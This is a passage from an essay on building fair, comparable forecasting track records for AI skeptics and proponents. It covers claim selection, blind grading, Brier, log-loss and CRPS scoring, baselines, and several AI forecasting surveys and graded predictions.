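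Many of the 2,218 claims aren't forecasts. One reader of the data found a claim that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand, which Claude had marked as supported. Marcus was correctly describing a flaw in a generated picture, but this is no evidence that he can predict anything. The dataset gives each claim a type, such as "descriptive" or "causal", so a reader could set the descriptions aside. Leaving them in can make the overall score very misleading. For example, a writer who gets 90% of 80 statements about the present right, but only 40% of 20 forecasts, would score 80% overall.

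A fair track record would also group claims that mean the same thing and grade each group once. Marcus shouldn't get 120 points for making similar claims about hallucinations 120 times, or lose a point every time he repeats the claim about the wall. Another reader suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true claim would count for less when its author had used it to support a false one. That would address a common complaint that Marcus draws sweeping conclusions from undisputed flaws.

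### Forecasters who grade themselves

Jessica Taylor's yearly reviews are smaller and state their limits more openly. *2025 in AI predictions* describes itself as a convenience sample, meaning that Taylor used predictions that were easy to find and preferred specific ones about the near future. Of the 12 predictions it grades for 2025, only two were that AI would fall short of something. Marcus's was right and Taylor's own was wrong, but two predictions are far too few to compare skeptics with proponents.

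Taylor's reviews also collect predictions before anyone knows how they will turn out, which is the method's best feature. The 2025 edition lists dozens by year, from 2026 to 2050, including some by skeptics. For example, Taylor G. Lunt predicted that AI would not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. Future reviews can grade these predictions without hindsight influencing which ones are included, though the list will still favor striking predictions.

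The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, has a complete record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next year, and the following edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. But the predictions came without probabilities, so we can't tell whether 48% is good. It would be very good if other people had given these events a 20% chance on average, and poor if they had given them 80%.

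Grading your own work also makes generous categories tempting. The first version of *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* had ten possible grades, and readers noticed that seven of them were ways of being right. The current version has five grades. Marcus used no fixed scale when he judged his 2022 essay about deep learning hitting a wall to be "bang on" in most respects. He conceded that it hadn't anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, might work.

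### Choosing the claims and the judges

A fair record would start with a list of people from both sides and the places where they publish. The organizers would agree on a rule for what counts as a forecast, such as any statement about something that hasn't happened yet. They would then collect every forecast or, if there were too many, draw a random sample. The sample needn't be huge. If people graded 200 randomly chosen claims from Goldblatt's dataset, the share they judged correct would usually be within about 7 percentage points of the share they would get by grading all 2,218.

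The judges shouldn't know who made each forecast. Someone else would have to restate it in plain words, because anyone who follows the debate would recognize Marcus's or Elon Musk's style even without the name. The forecaster could check the new wording before the judging began. At least two judges would grade each forecast independently. The organizers would publish how often the judges disagreed, and readers would need both scores if, for example, one judge gave Kurzweil 86% and another gave him 7%.

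Hiding who made each prediction would only partly blind the judges, because a judge who reads that a dishwasher robot won't be on sale by 2027 can guess which side predicted it. Mixing in predictions from people on neither side would help a little.

### The same questions for both sides

Two forecasters' records aren't comparable if they answered different questions, even if the grading is perfect. Marcus's 94% for 2025 is nearly double the State of AI Report's long-run score, but his list included some very safe predictions. To compare two forecasters, one has to ask them the same questions and get a probability for each.

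An online quiz by Nicholas Carlini does this for GPT-4. Players state the probability that the model can do each of 28 tasks, such as finding the best move in tic-tac-toe. The quiz scores them by log loss, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability they assigned to what happened. Saying 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69 per question. Assigning 99.9% to the wrong answer gives a loss of 6.9, so log loss penalizes overconfidence much more severely than the Brier score does.

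The players did badly. Their average loss was above 0.69 on 26 of the 28 tasks and about 1.40 overall, which is what someone would get by giving the truth a 25% chance every time. A few very overconfident players can raise this kind of average a lot, and the tasks weren't a random sample, since Carlini looks for ones that show surprising abilities or weaknesses. But everyone faced the same tasks, so Carlini could have compared skeptics with proponents if he had also asked players at the start which they were.

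The table shows how a comparison would work, using real outcomes and invented probabilities for four yes-or-no questions about what would happen by the end of 2025. SWE-bench Verified is a test in which models fix real software bugs.

| Question | Outcome | Skeptic | Proponent | Skeptic's score | Proponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold-medal score | Yes | 10% | 60% | 0.81 | 0.16 |
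| Over 75% on SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 50% | 95% | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| A Millennium Prize problem solved | No | 1% | 30% | 0.0001 | 0.09 |
| Over 75% on Humanity's Last Exam | No | 5% | 50% | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Each forecaster was closer to the truth on two questions, so counting wins would give a tie. The Brier score favors the proponent because the skeptic was confident and wrong about the olympiad. Without that question, the skeptic would win, with an average of 0.08 to the proponent's 0.11. Because one question can change the winner, four are far too few, and both sides need to approve the list before anyone answers.

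### Why "not by next year" earns easy points

Most dramatic events don't happen in any given year, so a person can build up an impressive record by predicting that they won't. In a 2022 review, Luu lists Bryan Caplan as 23 for 23 on his bets and attributes this to taking the safe side of bets that other people shouldn't have offered. Choosing such bets takes judgment, but Luu adds that someone using this method will never predict a big change until it is already very likely.

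Suppose that every January a skeptic gives an event a 5% chance of happening that year, and it happens in the tenth year. The skeptic scores 0.0025 in each of the first nine years and 0.90 in the tenth, for an average of 0.09. This looks much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, even though the skeptic still gave the event only a 5% chance in the year it happened.

The solution is to compare each forecast with other people's forecasts at the time. Suppose a crowd of forecasters also gives 5% in each of the first eight years, but then gives 30% in the ninth and 60% in the tenth. Subtracting the crowd's Brier score from the skeptic's gives zero for each of the first eight years, because their forecasts were the same. The skeptic does better by 0.09 in the ninth year and worse by 0.74 in the tenth. Overall, the skeptic scores 0.65 worse than the crowd, entirely because of the two years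 in which they disagreed.

This method can also mislead, because a poor forecast can still beat a worse crowd. Anyone who gave AI a 10% chance of olympiad gold in 2025 did better than the superforecasters, whose average was 2.3%, but 10% was still a poor forecast. A record should therefore also include two simple baselines that involve no judgment, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the recent trend continues.

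*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, contains a good example. Around New Year 2025, respondents to a survey by the website AI Digest predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of the year would be 88%. It was 81%, so they were off by 7 points. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of about 72%. Someone who simply repeated that number would have been off by 9 points, only slightly more. Extending the trend would have been least accurate, because the best score had been about 33% in August 2024, and a straight line from there through o3's score would have passed 100% by spring 2025.

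People who expected no progress on this question were almost as accurate as the crowd, partly because scores were already near the top of the scale. A forecast of no change should do much worse over a set of questions that also includes company revenues and new kinds of tasks, and a skeptic who does no better than that baseline hasn't shown any insight into language models.

### Scoring a date

Yes-or-no questions also treat a forecast that was a month late the same as one that was decades off. For forecasts of when something will happen, a better measure is the continuous ranked probability score. Let $F(t)$ be the probability the forecaster gives to the event happening by time $t$, and let $y$ be the time it happens. The score is

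$$\text{CRPS}=\int \big(F(t)-\mathbf{1}\{t\ge y\}\big)^2\,dt$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{t\ge y\}$ is 0 before the event and 1 afterward. In effect, this asks "will it have happened by now?" at every moment, gives each answer a Brier score, and adds them all up. Lower is better.

If the forecaster names a single date, $F$ jumps from 0 to 1 on that date. The forecast is then completely wrong between the predicted and actual dates and completely right the rest of the time, so its score is the number of years between the two dates. For an event in 2026, a forecast of 2025 has an error of one year and a forecast of 2040 has an error of fourteen. At the end of 2025, though, the first forecast would have counted as wrong on a yes-or-no scorecard and the second as right so far.

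The score also rewards people for admitting uncertainty. If the event happens in 2026, someone who gave equal chances to 2026 and 2036 is off by 0.5 for ten years and loses $0.5^2\times 10=2.5$ years. Someone who had committed to 2036 would lose ten.

The loss on an overdue forecast keeps growing until the event happens. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be extending people's lives faster than they aged, and in 2016 he predicted it for 2029. The first forecast still counts and is now about 15 years overdue. A forecast of "never" would be off by an infinite number of years if the event happened, so the organizers also have to set a final date, such as 2060, and stop counting there.

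A scorecard that included only events that have happened would favor proponents, because it would limit how wrong an early forecast could be. Someone forecasting in 2024 can be at most two years too early about an event that happens in 2026, but can be too late by any number of years. The list therefore has to include events that haven't happened, such as the arrival of AI that can do every job. One could also measure errors by how many times the predicted wait would have to double or halve to equal the real one. For the 2026 event, a 2024 forecast of 2025 would be off by one doubling and a forecast of 2040 by three halvings, which is less lopsided than errors of one year and fourteen years.

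### Surveys and joint projects

AI Digest's yearly survey is one of the closest things to a fair record so far. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025. Because OpenAI announced o3 partway through, the organizers could also compare forecasts made before and after the announcement. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

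These results are useful but don't settle much between skeptics and proponents. The participants were volunteers and could skip any question, so they didn't all answer the same ones. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the survey tracks something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and speeds up progress. Dean and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, which published that scenario. Skeptics would probably have chosen different questions, such as how often models fail on puzzles they haven't seen before, so each side should write half of the questions.

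The AI Futures Project has also graded *AI 2027*, which predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion in 2025. The actual figure was about $20 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI can do reliably grew 1.04 times as fast as in the project's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph it had published, which contained an error. The project was right to report both numbers, because readers saw the graph.

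The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament with superforecasters, now has a standing panel of experts. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the panel's forecast that by 2030 AI will use 7% of US electricity, up from 1%, and assist with 18% of work hours, up from 2%. These are good questions for both sides to forecast, because nobody can dispute the answers by redefining intelligence. But they don't directly measure generality, because AI could assist with 18% of work hours without being able to handle unfamiliar problems.

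In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects by 2100. The worried group gave this a 20% chance and the skeptical group 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds. Neither group changed its estimate much during the project, and they expected one of the best questions they found to close the gap by only about one percentage point. This suggests that two sides can agree on many near-term questions and learn little about what divides them, though a dispute about what language models can do should be easier to settle by 2030 than one about danger.

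In November 2025, some of the people behind *AI 2027* published a joint essay with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will change society slowly. They agreed that models would probably soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and that AI might still regularly fail at mundane tasks. This suggests that more questions about benchmarks wouldn't help much to decide between the two camps.

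*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) turns a specific skeptical forecast into a question. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Ren and Khoja describe this as a prediction for at least the next decade, and they give a 60% chance that the prediction would fail by the end of November 2026.

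That date has just passed, and the answer is disputable. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. But *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) found a statistical tie between teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. Ren and Khoja's question is about "most trained humans", whom the bots probably do beat, but the notes below it mention expert forecasters, whom the bots only matched. The two sides could easily have agreed on one wording, but they forecast slightly different things. Narayanan and Kapoor had stressed teams of people with simple automated tools, while Ren and Khoja specified people working without AI.

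For other questions on Ren and Khoja's list, skeptics need only add their own probabilities. Ren and Khoja give an 85% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases. Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage includes the same task, so Marcus could already publish his own probability.

### Whether explanations matter more than hit rates

A skeptic might object that a scientist's job is to explain how language models work, and that guessing dates is a different skill. Someone who understood the models well could still get the dates wrong by misjudging how much money companies would spend on them, and someone else could get them right by luck.

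Luu's 2022 review has good examples of the second kind. In 1998 Dixon predicted that software would always be buggy, and so far he has been right. His reason was that new computer chips would come out so often that programmers would constantly be rewriting their code, but such rewriting causes hardly any bugs. He also correctly predicted that people would back up their files online. He thought they would do it because a backup would take thousands of floppy disks, but disks that held fifty times as much were already common. These two correct predictions are not a good reason to trust Dixon's next forecast about software.

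This is a good reason to look at more than hit rates, but hit rates still matter. Luck evens out over a hundred questions, and anyone who understands the models much better than their opponents do should make more accurate predictions on at least some kinds of questions. If a theory never changes the probability its holder gives to anything observable, no track record can count for or against it.

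Forecasters can also record their explanations as forecasts. In 2024 an AI system from Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, so it was reasonable to expect that a gold medal would require a proof checker. Suppose a forecaster had given a 60% chance of gold in 2025 and, if that happened, only a 30% chance that the system would win it without a proof checker. OpenAI's model then reached the gold-medal score by writing proofs in ordinary prose, with no tools. The forecaster would get a respectable Brier score of 0.16 for the medal and a bad one, 0.49, for the explanation.

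The second number matters most for skeptics who think that progress requires symbolic parts. Some explanations may go ungraded for years because companies disclose so little. But the forecaster will have stated a reason in advance and can't replace it with a better one after seeing the result.
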